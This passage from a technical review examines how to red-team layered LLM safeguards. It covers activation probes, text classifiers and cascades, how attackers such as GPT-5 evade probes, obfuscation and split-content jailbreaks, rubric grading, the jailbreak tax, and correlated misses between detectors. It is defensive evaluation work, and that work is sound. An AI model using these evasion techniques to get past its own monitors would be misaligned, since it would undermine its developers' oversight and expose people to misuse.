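| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

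GPT-5 improved greatly with feedback and could describe what worked. When Blandfort and Graham confined the conversations to particular settings, such as medicine or finance, GPT-5 still got more than two thirds of its high-stakes conversations past a second probe, on a smaller model. False alarms became much harder to produce, though GPT-5 found that this probe classified a 99-cent purchase as high-stakes if the conversation included enough intimidating legal language.

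The exact figures are less reliable than the trend. Each first-round figure comes from about 25 conversations, five in each of five runs. Results varied a lot between runs: Gemma-3-27B fooled the probe 78% of the time in one run and never in two others. Blandfort and Graham disagreed with some of the judge's labels. They also set the probe's threshold at a probability of 0.5 instead of calibrating it to a fixed false-alarm rate, so the miss rates don't correspond to the operating points developers usually report.

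The set-up also made the attacker's job easier than it would be in practice. The attacker wrote both sides of each conversation, whereas a real user writes only the prompts and has to get the guarded model to produce the harmful part. The attacker also learned whether the probe alone had fired, which a joint system doesn't have to reveal. Blandfort and Graham conclude that a probe should not be the only control where attackers have strong incentives. That seems fair, but we can't tell from their experiment how much a text classifier would have added.

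Feedback does not always help this much. In their work on cyber misuse, Kramár and colleagues first built an attacker model that revised its prompts after learning whether they had succeeded. It did not do significantly better than a model that rewrote each request once. Those single rewrites got past the team's chosen probe 42% of the time and past Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, 21% of the time.

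It is also hard to fix a probe using the failures such a test finds. *Coverage, Not Difficulty* describes probes retrained on conversations from a similar attacker and judge. Accuracy rose by 0.12 for a probe that checks whether replies follow instructions, 0.05 for a high-stakes probe, and less than 0.01 for a probe for harmful replies, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None of the retrained probes beat the best one trained on ordinary synthetic data.

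Citing earlier work, Blandfort and Graham report that attackers with full access to the model can reliably hide unsafe states from probes.

### What government testers could see

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have had far more access than any customer. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both tested several versions of its classifiers, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

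Anthropic gave the testers prototypes of safeguards it had not yet deployed, and versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded. The testers could develop an attack on an unguarded model and then refine it against progressively stronger protection. They also received descriptions of the architecture, records of known weaknesses, and the detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests. They could see classifier scores in real time. On the ladder, this is nearly complete knowledge plus access to scores. Anthropic does not list the classifiers' weights or the guarded models' activations among the things it shared.

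The testers found that some text could cause the classifiers to misinterpret their input, and that disguised or encoded content could get past them. The classifiers were also vulnerable to harmful material split into pieces that looked innocent. One universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful questions in a domain, led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards because a patch would not have fixed the underlying problem. The testers also built automated systems to improve attacks, and used one to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

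OpenAI gave AISI similar access for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, including prototypes, internal policy guidance and models with some guardrails removed. It also turned off certain mitigations on request and let AISI read its safety monitors' written reasoning, which can be more useful than a score because it shows why a monitor flagged something. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says the work led to security improvements at both companies (NIST, 2025).

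These accounts mostly concern text classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* thanks AISI, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI in its acknowledgements for testing "various versions" of Anthropic's system, but does not say whether those included the version with a probe. So there is no public record of what government testers could see of the probe, or how well it withstood their attacks.

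This kind of access is voluntary and can end. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI (Ruberry, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). Later that month, the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By October, the US government had reversed its request that companies withhold unreleased models from AISI, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

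### Realistic attackers and conservative tests

Some people object that tests with this much access understate a system's robustness. A real attacker has no unguarded copy of Claude to practise on and can't see the classifier scores. Aremu and colleagues otherwise assume a very well-informed attacker, but they accept that keeping weights and deployment details secret may already protect some systems. The objection is strongest for probes on closed models, because outsiders can't directly see the activations.

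The opposing view, that testers should get extra access, draws on Kerckhoffs's principle. This 1883 principle from cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Secrets leak through publications, former employees and patient experimentation, and a developer can't easily tell when this has happened. Testers also have limited time, while attackers can keep going for years. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that a time-limited exercise with human testers could severely overestimate security. On this view, extra access partly makes up for the missing time and gives a conservative estimate of security.

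Kerckhoffs's principle is hard to apply to ordinary detectors because they have no key to keep secret. An attacker who knows everything about such a detector, including its weights, has an exact copy of it, and any input that gets past the copy also gets past the original. In a test that grants this much knowledge, attackers may defeat two systems that would differ greatly in practice. Extra access also gives a conservative estimate of robustness only if testers use it well, so testers with strong access should also run the attacks that need less.

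Testers should attack the system at two levels of access, at the same operating point, and report both results. At the outsider level, they have a customer's access, the published documentation and any public models they want to practise on. At the insider level, they also have the design documents, the harm policy, an unguarded model and the scores of each detector. For a system with a probe, the insider level should include probe scores on any text the testers submit, and preferably gradients too. If insiders succeed on 60% of target questions and outsiders on 5%, the system resists outsiders largely because of what they don't know or can't see, and a leak could be serious. If outsiders do better than insiders, the insiders have missed attacks that were available to them.

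Anthropic's experience with its cascade of two text classifiers shows why testing only one level of attacker access isn't enough. Participants in its bounty programme had ordinary query access plus sample questions and grading criteria. They submitted 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that drew detailed answers to all the target questions. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not state what access those experts had, so skill and effort could explain the difference just as well as access could. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

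### Account bans and offline monitoring

Real attackers can lose their accounts, because a provider can review flagged conversations later and close the accounts behind them. Many tests remove this limit, and testers usually have permission to fail as often as necessary. In its bounty programme, Anthropic counted only queries from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the programme for other purposes. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic was about 0.05%, so every participant who counted had a refusal rate at least a hundred times the normal one, which would make their account easy to spot in live use.

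Bans matter most for the layer that attackers cannot practise on offline. In the GPT-5 test above, 49% of the conversations in the missed-detection task succeeded, so about 51 in a run of 100 failed. An attacker who triggered even half that many alerts on a live misuse detector might lose the account before learning much. Attackers who prepare on a substitute need far fewer live attempts, which gives the provider less to notice, but a good substitute for a probe on a closed model is hard to find.

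How much protection this adds depends on how easily an attacker can open new accounts, how quickly the provider reviews its alerts, and whether it can link accounts to each other. Kramár and colleagues concede that their detection techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and suggest supplementing them with measures aimed at users. A developer can test those measures by leaving them on at the outsider level. If that would end the test too soon, the developer can let testers continue, record when each account would have been closed, and separately count the attacks that succeeded before that point.

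## What counts as getting past every layer at once

A joint bypass is a single attempt in which the model doesn't refuse, the detectors don't stop the exchange, and the answer is detailed and accurate enough to use. Aremu and colleagues had their adaptive attacker try to meet the first two conditions, drawing out harmful output and evading detection with the same prompt. Usefulness is a separate condition because many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse.

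To write this as a formula, take an attempt $a$. Let $C(a)$ be 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses. Let $B_t(a)$ be 1 if the deployed decision rule blocks the exchange at checkpoint $t$, where checkpoint 0 is the check on the prompt alone and checkpoint $T$ is the end of the answer. Let $R(a)$ be the amount of harmful detail in the answer, $R_0$ the average amount when the same model answers without safeguards, and $\theta$ the fraction of $R_0$ that counts as enough. Then

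$$J(a) = \mathbf{1}[C(a)=1]\cdot \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{0\le t\le T} B_t(a)=0\Big]\cdot \mathbf{1}[R(a)\ge \theta R_0]$$

Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so $J(a)$ is 1 only if all three are true. The middle term uses a maximum, so one block at any checkpoint defeats the attempt.

All the conditions have to hold on the same attempt. Suppose a tester tries one question three times. On the first try, the model gives a full answer but the system blocks it. On the second, the model refuses, so the system blocks nothing. On the third, an answer gets through but contains almost no detail. Every condition holds at least once, but the tester never receives a detailed answer.

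For $n$ target questions, with up to $K$ attempts $a_{i1},\dots,a_{iK}$ at question $i$, the joint success rate is the share of questions with at least one joint bypass:

$$S_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k\le K} J(a_{ik})$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the ordinary per-question success rate in the same form, with a grader's verdict in place of $J$.

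### The decision rule sets the target

The middle condition refers to the developer's deployed rule, and changing that rule changes which attempts succeed even if both detectors stay the same. For example, a cascade like Anthropic's, with invented thresholds, might escalate an exchange to the text classifier if the probe logit exceeds 0. It would then block the exchange if 0.55 times the probe logit plus 0.45 times the classifier logit exceeds 1. The table compares this cascade with two simpler rules on three attempts.

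| Probe logit, classifier logit | Cascade with weighted sum | Block if either exceeds 1 | Block only if both exceed 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5, 4 | Passes, as the classifier never runs | Blocks | Passes |
| 0.5, 1 | Escalates, then passes at 0.725 | Passes | Passes |
| 0.5, 2 | Escalates, then blocks at 1.175 | Blocks | Passes |

If the model gives a useful harmful answer each time, the attacker succeeds on two of three attempts against the cascade, one against the "either" rule, and all three against the "both" rule.

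The first attempt is the easiest to misjudge. Its weighted sum would be 1.525, well over the limit, so a tester who ran both detectors on the saved transcript and applied the formula would record a block, but in live use the user would get the answer. The outcome also changes abruptly at the escalation threshold. With the classifier logit still at 4, a probe logit of 0.1 gives a weighted sum of 1.855 and the answer is blocked, while a probe logit of −0.1 lets the answer through.

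With every blocking threshold set to 1, the cascade always falls between the other two rules in strictness. If both logits exceed 1, their weighted average does too, and the average can exceed 1 only if at least one logit does. Real systems may not follow this order, because a developer would normally adjust each rule until it blocked the same share of harmless traffic, and the thresholds would then differ.

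A test therefore has to score the deployed rule, including the software that carries it out. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* traces it to an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would have counted the attempt as stopped. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues mention other infrastructure bugs that acted as jailbreaks, and recommend testing the system end to end.

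The formula also counts an attempt as a failure when the system blocks it only after harmful text has reached the user. Testers can cover this case by grading the text the user received before the block and reporting late blocks separately.

Scoring the whole system doesn't show which part let an attack through, so for every attempt testers should also record whether the model refused, the probe's scores, whether the system escalated the exchange, the classifier's score if it ran, the combined score, the position of any block, and the text the user received. After the test, the developer can run the text classifier on exchanges that never reached it, as long as these extra scores don't change the verdict. For the pair (−0.5, 4), this would show that a lower escalation threshold would have stopped the attempt. If the classifier logit had been −2, escalation would have made no difference, and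 the developer would need a better detector.

### Attacks that damage the answer

Many attacks disguise the request, the answer or both, so the model has to work through the disguise while solving the problem. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses under two attacks that split a request into pieces and obscure the output. They tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly without obfuscation, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The lower score is only slightly better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options.

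The questions in that test are harmless, which is what makes the answers easy to mark. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, built a whole evaluation on the same idea. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so the researchers made models refuse ordinary questions instead. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology, and they reworded sums to mention things like bombs so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse them. They then applied eight attacks and compared the answers with the known solutions. If $A_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $A_J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack, the jailbreak tax is

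$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}$$

$A_J$ leaves out refusals because counting them would make an attack that rarely works look like one that ruins the answers. For the Opus 4 scores, the formula gives a tax of about 56% for one attack and 34% for the other.

Some attacks barely reduced a model's accuracy, while one that repeatedly rewrites the prompt removed up to 92% of it in mathematics. How often an attack overcame refusals did not predict how much accuracy the model lost, so a ranking by bypass rate alone can put a nearly useless attack at the top.

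Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger Llama models lost no less accuracy than smaller ones when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable Claude models lost less. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks, and most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. This is partly because 19 of the jailbreaks use ciphers, and stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't. Both studies could be right, since they used different attacks and different families of models, but the newer one is a better guide to current systems.

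Jailbreaks still reduce model performance in some cases. Across the Claude models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a benchmark that mostly tests recall of biology. In a preliminary experiment with an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average.

Under the strongest automated attack in the study, Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy, and 92% to 100% of the attack's exchanges got past the deployed classifier, depending on the guarded model. These figures come close to describing a joint bypass but don't measure one, because the evasion rate comes from 25 harmful biology prompts and the accuracy loss from harmless benchmark questions. A refusal would also count as evasion if the classifier let it pass. The paper describes the detector as an exchange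 classifier, so the result may not reflect which exchanges a probe would escalate.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases, developers' arguments that a model is safe enough to release, should not rely on jailbreaks making the model less capable. Testers therefore have to check whether the harmful answers themselves meet the detail condition, without assuming that a bypass is useful or that a complicated one is useless.

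### Rubric grading

Anthropic checks the detail condition with rubric grading, which compares each answer with what an unguarded model would have written. In the procedure that *Constitutional Classifiers* describes, a version of the model without safety training answers the target question five times. A language model lists the key points in each answer, grouped by topic, and merges the lists into one rubric. The grader then counts how many topics a submitted answer covers. In the automated tests, another step first turns encoded or otherwise disguised answers into plain English, because the grader would give no credit to an answer it couldn't read.

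The pass mark depends on how much of the merged rubric an unguarded answer covers on average, which is typically about two thirds. If the rubric has 15 topics and unguarded answers cover 10 on average, an answer with 5 topics reaches half the unguarded score, the standard in Anthropic's bounty programmes. An answer can therefore count as half as detailed as an unguarded one while covering only a third of the rubric.

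The automated tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* used a lower threshold. A response had to cover at least a quarter of the unguarded average number of topics, and no fewer than two, which comes to 3 topics in the same example. A language model also had to confirm that the response answered the original question. Anthropic used this second definition when it reported that the share of successful attacks fell from 86% to under 5% with its first classifiers.

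The detail condition can decide most outcomes in a test. Sharma and colleagues took a sample of prompts from their first bounty programme and ran them on a model with neither safety training nor detectors. Only about 16% produced an answer that passed the half-detail mark. The researchers think the rate was this low because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. The rate was about 14% with safety training, 2% when an input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. A reader who saw only the last figure might think the classifiers had stopped 99.5% of working attacks, but most of the prompts failed even without defences. Testers can avoid this mistake by also running every attempt on the unguarded model.

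### Mistakes by the grader

The most successful participants in that programme mainly exploited the grading. Some replaced the target question with a harmless-sounding paraphrase, and others obtained answers so long that they covered the rubric topics. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than their scores suggest. The bounty grading did not include the final check that the response answered the original question, and this check might have caught some of those answers.

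Other graders can be much further off. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared automatic graders with the median of five people's ratings for each of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, a grader that only searched for refusal phrases scored responses 0.48 too high on average. The researchers' own grader gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the answer is. It scored responses only 0.01 too high on average, and its typical error on a single response was about 0.08. Agreement was good, but the researchers had chosen questions that a person with internet access could answer within an hour. A language model may not be able to recognise a convincing but wrong answer about advanced weapons research, and the human raters might not have recognised one either.

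The choice of grader can reverse a comparison between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. Out of 150 combinations of request and model, a search for refusal phrases counted 144 successes, a trained classifier counted 94, and a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions counted 4. Of 50 final responses the researchers looked at, 31 merely translated the request back into English. No grader was consistently the strictest. For an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction, the trained classifier counted no successes and the language model counted 56. Without human labels for those responses, we can't tell which grader was more accurate.

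Grading errors also accumulate when an attacker makes many attempts, because one success is enough for a question to count toward the joint success rate. A grader that looks accurate on single answers may therefore be unusable for a long test. If it wrongly accepts 1% of useless answers, and its mistakes are independent, 90 useless answers to one question have about a 60% chance of producing at least one false success ($1 - 0.99^{90} \approx 0.60$).

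Human experts should review every attempt that the grader counts as a joint bypass, which is usually feasible because there are few. They should also review a random sample of the answers that reached the user but that the grader marked as not detailed enough. Checking only the successes would correct false alarms but not missed bypasses, making the system look safer than it is.

### What a pass mark hides

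A single pass mark reduces a range of outcomes to success or failure, so the result can depend heavily on where the mark is set. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, nine of the 113 reports had passing answers to more than six of the ten questions when the mark was half the unguarded model's detail. When Sharma and colleagues required the full level of detail, no report had passing answers to more than five. Participants earned their payment at the half mark, so they had little reason to try for more, and the results may understate what they could have obtained. Anthropic's later programmes also recognised a "strong pass", which *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines as at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail.

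An attacker can also combine answers that would each fail the test alone. Suppose an unguarded answer covers 10 topics, and two attempts at the same question each yield 4, with no overlap. Both fall below the threshold of 5, but together they cover 8. The formula for $J(a)$ scores each attempt separately, so it gives zero for both and doesn't count the combined answer. A tester can add a second score for each question, based on all the text that reached the user across all attempts.

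Rubrics count topics equally, although one missing step may make the rest useless and another may be in any textbook. They also give credit for matching the unguarded model, whether or not that model is right. And because the pass mark is set at half of what the unguarded model covers, it changes when a developer upgrades the model. If unguarded answers go from 6 topics to 12, the pass mark rises from 3 to 6, and some answers that used to pass will fail, though they are no less dangerous. Reporting the best rubric score for each question, alongside the pass rate and the unguarded average, would let readers apply a different mark.

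### A probe tested by its own author

Researchers who propose a detector can run this kind of test themselves. Subhadip Mitra did so in June 2026 in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, which introduced a probe that reads the model's activations during the first five tokens of an answer and halts the answer if it looks harmful. The "probe-aware" attempts were those with the lowest probe scores among 21 candidates. The paper reported these results, with 20 attempts in each row:

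| Model | Attempts | Caught by the probe | Harmful answer despite the probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 80% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe-aware | 65% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | Standard | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | Probe-aware | 0% | 40% |

These figures are no longer evidence about the probe. In November 2026, Mitra added a note explaining that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. Those results include the comparison between attacks designed around the stretch of text the probe reads and attacks selected for low scores.

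The paper is still useful because it reports both the catch rate and the success rate for the same attempts. Its table shows that on Mistral, the probe missed every probe-aware attempt, but only 40% of those attempts produced a harmful answer. If the paper had reported only the miss rate, it would have looked as if every attempt succeeded.

The design had weaknesses apart from the coding errors. The test used a keyword rule to identify harmful output, so it did not check for useful detail. Mitra did not run the adaptive attempts on Llama with the probe switched off, so there is no way to tell how many would have failed without it. With only 20 attempts, a measured success rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 52%. The test also did not include a separate text classifier, so it could not measure how often an attack would bypass both the probe and a classifier at once.

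The attack on the prompt-injection probe in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* had to lower the probe's score while still getting the model to comply with the injection. This makes the fall in the probe's catch rate more informative, because an attack can easily lower a detector's score if it no longer has to work on the model.

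## Why miss rates of separate layers cannot be multiplied

Testing each detector separately is easier than testing the whole system, but multiplying their miss rates gives the joint miss rate only if the detectors miss attacks independently. Suppose the probe misses 5% of attacks at its operating point and the text classifier misses 4%. If those misses were independent, a system that blocks whenever either detector fires would miss 4% of 5%, or 0.2%. The probe reads activations and the classifier reads text, but this difference does not guarantee independence.

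Multiplying the probe's miss rate by the classifier's does not give a reliable combined miss rate, even if both rates are accurate, because detectors that read different inputs can still miss the same attacks. A well-disguised request may look harmless in the text and also produce activations that resemble those of a harmless request, so an attempt that gets past the probe is more likely than average to get past the classifier. The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, but attackers can choose which attacks to use.

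### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 attempts past both detectors, with these invented results:

| | Classifier misses | Classifier catches | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe misses | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Probe catches | 28 | 922 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

If the misses were independent, we would expect 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 2 joint misses, but there are 12. The classifier misses 24% of the attempts that the probe misses (12 out of 50), compared with 4% of all attempts.

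The separate miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ only limit the joint rate $p_{12}$ to a range:

$$\max(0,\; p_1+p_2-1) \le p_{12} \le \min(p_1, p_2)$$

Here, that allows anywhere from 0 to 40 joint misses. If there are 40, every attempt that gets past the classifier also gets past the probe, so adding the probe doesn't stop any more attacks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same point about AI safety techniques in general: if the failures of ten techniques are perfectly correlated, using all ten gives no more protection than using one.

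The joint rate depends on the correlation $\phi$ between the two kinds of miss:

$$p_{12} = p_1p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the example, a correlation of $\phi \approx 0.23$ makes joint misses six times as common as independence predicts. When both layers rarely miss, the product of their miss rates is so small that even a weak correlation can make the joint miss rate many times larger.

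The more accurate of two classifiers is therefore not always the better one to pair with a probe. A classifier that missed 10% of attempts, independently of what the probe missed, would leave about 5 attempts that both layers missed, instead of 12.

### When one technique causes all the joint misses

Now suppose all 12 joint misses come from the 20 attempts that use one technique. The average joint miss rate is still 1.2%, but an attacker who keeps using that technique succeeds 60% of the time. If each try is independent, three tries give a 94% chance of at least one success.

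A test set without this family would not have revealed the joint misses. Assuming both detectors catch the family's other eight attempts, the 980 attempts outside the family include 38 probe misses, 28 classifier misses and no joint misses. Independence would predict about one joint miss, so the two layers would seem to complement each other slightly better than independent layers.

The average also depends on how many attempts of each kind the testers collected. If they had recorded 180 more attempts from the same family, with the same success rate, both detectors would have missed 120 of 1,180 attempts. The joint miss rate would have risen from 1.2% to about 10%, even though neither detector had changed.

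Misses can be correlated even if the detectors share no specific flaw, because some attempts are harder to catch than others. Suppose 90% of attempts are easy, and each detector misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and the probe misses 41% of them while the classifier misses 31%. Suppose also that the misses are independent within each group. The overall miss rates are again 5% and 4%, but there are about 13 joint misses per 1,000 attempts. Eckhardt and Lee showed this effect for programs that separate teams had written to do the same job.

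### Different mechanisms, shared mistakes

Detectors that work in very different ways can make mistakes that are closer to independent than those of similar detectors. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for systems that check an AI agent's actions before they run, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. A set of hand-written text-matching rules missed 13.4%. Only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

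Yang expresses such results as the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate:

$$n = \frac{\ln p_{12}}{\ln\sqrt{p_1p_2}}$$

Two independent layers give $n = 2$, while two layers with equal miss rates and identical misses give $n = 1$. The invented probe and classifier above give $n = 1.4$. When actions referred to a human reviewer counted as misses, Yang's pairs of judges had an $n$ between 1.2 and 1.4, and pairs that combined rules with a judge had an $n$ between 1.9 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

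A probe paired with a text classifier falls between the two groups. The probe and the classifier take different inputs, but both learn from examples, unlike the rules in Yang's test. Anthropic even trained its probe on a text classifier's scores.

Yang's finding that the layers' misses were nearly independent also applies only to the actions tested. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the misses of each pairing of rules with a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Neither test included an attacker who adapted to the checks. As Yang points out, someone familiar with the rules could word a harmful action to avoid every pattern they look for, which would leave only the judge to fool.

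Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found a weakness that activation probes and text classifiers share. They tested detectors meant to check whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Deleting the rule or swapping it for another left the accuracy of every classifier and probe unchanged. This is unsurprising for the classifiers that never receive the rule. But one that does receive it could identify the relevant clause over 90% of the time, and still barely changed its verdict when the researchers replaced the clause with one permitting the conduct. The finding may not apply to misuse detectors, but it shows that reading activations instead of text doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

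### Recorded attacks on probes and text classifiers

The idea that probes and text classifiers complement each other predates Anthropic's production system. A 2024 workshop paper, *Activation Monitoring*, reported that the two methods' errors were uncorrelated. The best-known evidence is in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where Anthropic's probe-classifier ensemble missed fewer attacks than either detector alone on roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges.

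Cunningham, Wei and colleagues held every detector and ensemble to the same refusal rate, so the ensemble did not gain its advantage by blocking more harmless traffic. They tuned its weight on the test set, but this probably helped it only slightly. An ensemble of two text classifiers outperformed its members by much less.

To explain the difference, the researchers compared the detectors' scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two detectors agree when ranking the attempts from least to most suspicious. The correlation was lower between the probe and the text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 than between that classifier and a smaller one.

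A low rank correlation is encouraging, but it does not measure joint misses. It covers the whole ranking, whereas joint misses depend only on which attempts fall below both thresholds. Two extreme cases, using the same miss rates as before, illustrate the problem:

| How the detectors rank 1,000 attempts | Rank correlation | Joint misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same 40 attempts rank lowest for both, and the rankings are otherwise unrelated | about 0.12 | 40 |
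| The rankings agree except among the lowest 90, where the probe puts one group of 50 at the bottom and the classifier puts the other 40 there | about 0.999 | 0 |

In the first case, the rankings barely agree, but the probe misses everything the classifier misses. In the second, the rankings agree almost perfectly, but the detectors never miss the same attempt. Real detectors are unlikely to be this extreme, but we can only find out how many attempts both miss by counting them at the thresholds in use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not report that count.

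The choice of attacks may also have made the probe look more complementary to the text classifiers than it would be against a new attacker. Anthropic added the probe later, so the testers probably produced most of the recorded exchanges while attacking systems guarded by text classifiers. Nobody had yet tried to find the probe's weaknesses. Attacks developed against one text classifier are likely to work on similar ones, which would raise the correlation between those classifiers.

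Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute their earlier cascade's slight advantage to uncorrelated errors, but those errors were false alarms. Two detectors that raise different false alarms can still miss the same attacks.

In Google DeepMind's work on Gemini, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of prompts made with publicly known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, missed 8.7%. On the rewritten requests described earlier, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. This suggests that the detectors have partly different weaknesses. Multiplying the two rates for the rewritten requests gives a joint miss rate of 9%, but the share that both detectors miss could be anywhere from 0% to 21% given those rates.

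The cascade had a lower overall error than Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost. That error combines misses with false alarms, so it does not show how often both detectors missed the same attack. It was also measured on fixed sets of prompts that nobody had adapted to the cascade.

### Attacking each layer, then both together

To find out how much protection a second layer adds, a tester should attack the probe alone, the text classifier alone, and then the deployed combination. A fourth run with no detectors would show how often the model itself stops the attacks. Every run should use the same guarded model, target questions, level of access and budget, and the attacker should be free to adapt anew in each one. An attempt should count as a success only if it produces a harmful answer the attacker could use. If people carry out the attacks, each run needs different people of similar skill,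 because anyone who has attacked one version would have a head start on the next.

Suppose attackers succeed on 40% of questions against the probe alone and 30% against the text classifier alone. If they still succeed on 30% when both are running, the probe has added no measurable protection. A rate of 12% would match the product of the two rates, but only for that attacker and budget. The rate could also be much lower than 12%, because the attacker needs a single prompt that evades both detectors, and such prompts may be rare even if each detector is easy to evade separately.

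When removing a detector, the tester also has to decide whether to change the remaining detector's threshold. Leaving it unchanged measures what the removed detector contributes to the deployed system, but the reduced system will usually block a smaller share of harmless traffic. A second run, with the remaining detector made strict enough to block the same share of harmless traffic as the pair, would show whether one stricter detector could do as well as two.

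The effect of removing a layer from a cascade depends on what happens to the inputs that layer would have handled. A tester who switches off the text classifier in Anthropic's production system has to choose what to do with the 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates. If the system lets all of it through, it can't block anything, and if it blocks all of it, it refuses about a hundred times as much traffic as before. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) examined a similar problem in a system that guards against prompt injection. The measured effect of removing one layer varied by a factor of 56, depending on what happened to its inputs and which outcomes counted as a block.

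*Deletion Is Not Substitution* recommends that testers report what they did with those inputs and how many were attacks. It also recommends replacing the layer with one that always gives the same verdict. If the attack success rate is the same whether that verdict is "harmful" or "harmless", the layer's verdicts made no difference to the test, perhaps because no successful attack reached it. None of the 19 layered defences the paper reviewed had been tested this way.

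Alotaibi and Ahmed came closest to the full comparison. They attacked seven safeguards separately, then attacked the complete stack, a six-layer version without the text classifier, and four pairs of safeguards. They also measured how often different safeguards missed the same prompt.

Attacked separately, the six safeguards each let through between 65% and 75% of the harmful requests. Multiplying those rates gives about 14%, although this counts the model's own resistance six times. For 47% of the requests, the separate attacks succeeded against every safeguard. When the researchers attacked all six safeguards together, they succeeded on 57%. None of the four pairs of safeguards let through fewer requests than its stronger member did alone. One pair, two probes reading different layers of the same model, let through 75%, compared with 73% for the better probe.

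The researchers attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the safeguards, but some of it may be due to chance. Their attack involves a random search, so it can fail on a request in one run and succeed in another. Against the model with no safeguards, each run succeeded on about 74% of requests, and the correlation between runs was 0.62. By the formula given earlier, two such runs would both succeed on about 67% of requests. This 7-point drop occurs without any detectors and is about as large as the gaps for the four pairs. A tester who runs the attack only once per layer could therefore mistake an unlucky search for protection. Repeating each run would help to distinguish chance failures from the effect of the safeguards.

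The run without detectors also shows why the results of two safeguards had a correlation of 1. Neither blocked any of the 800 prompts that the researchers gave to every safeguard, so both left the model's answers unchanged.

*DefenseComposer* (2026) also attacked complete stacks, in this case ones built to stop prompt injection. With at most five attempts per task, an automated search got through every stack tested, including some that had stopped all or nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. In one comparison using fixed attacks, a four-layer stack and a smaller one each let through 8% of the attacks, but the four-layer stack completed fewer ordinary tasks.

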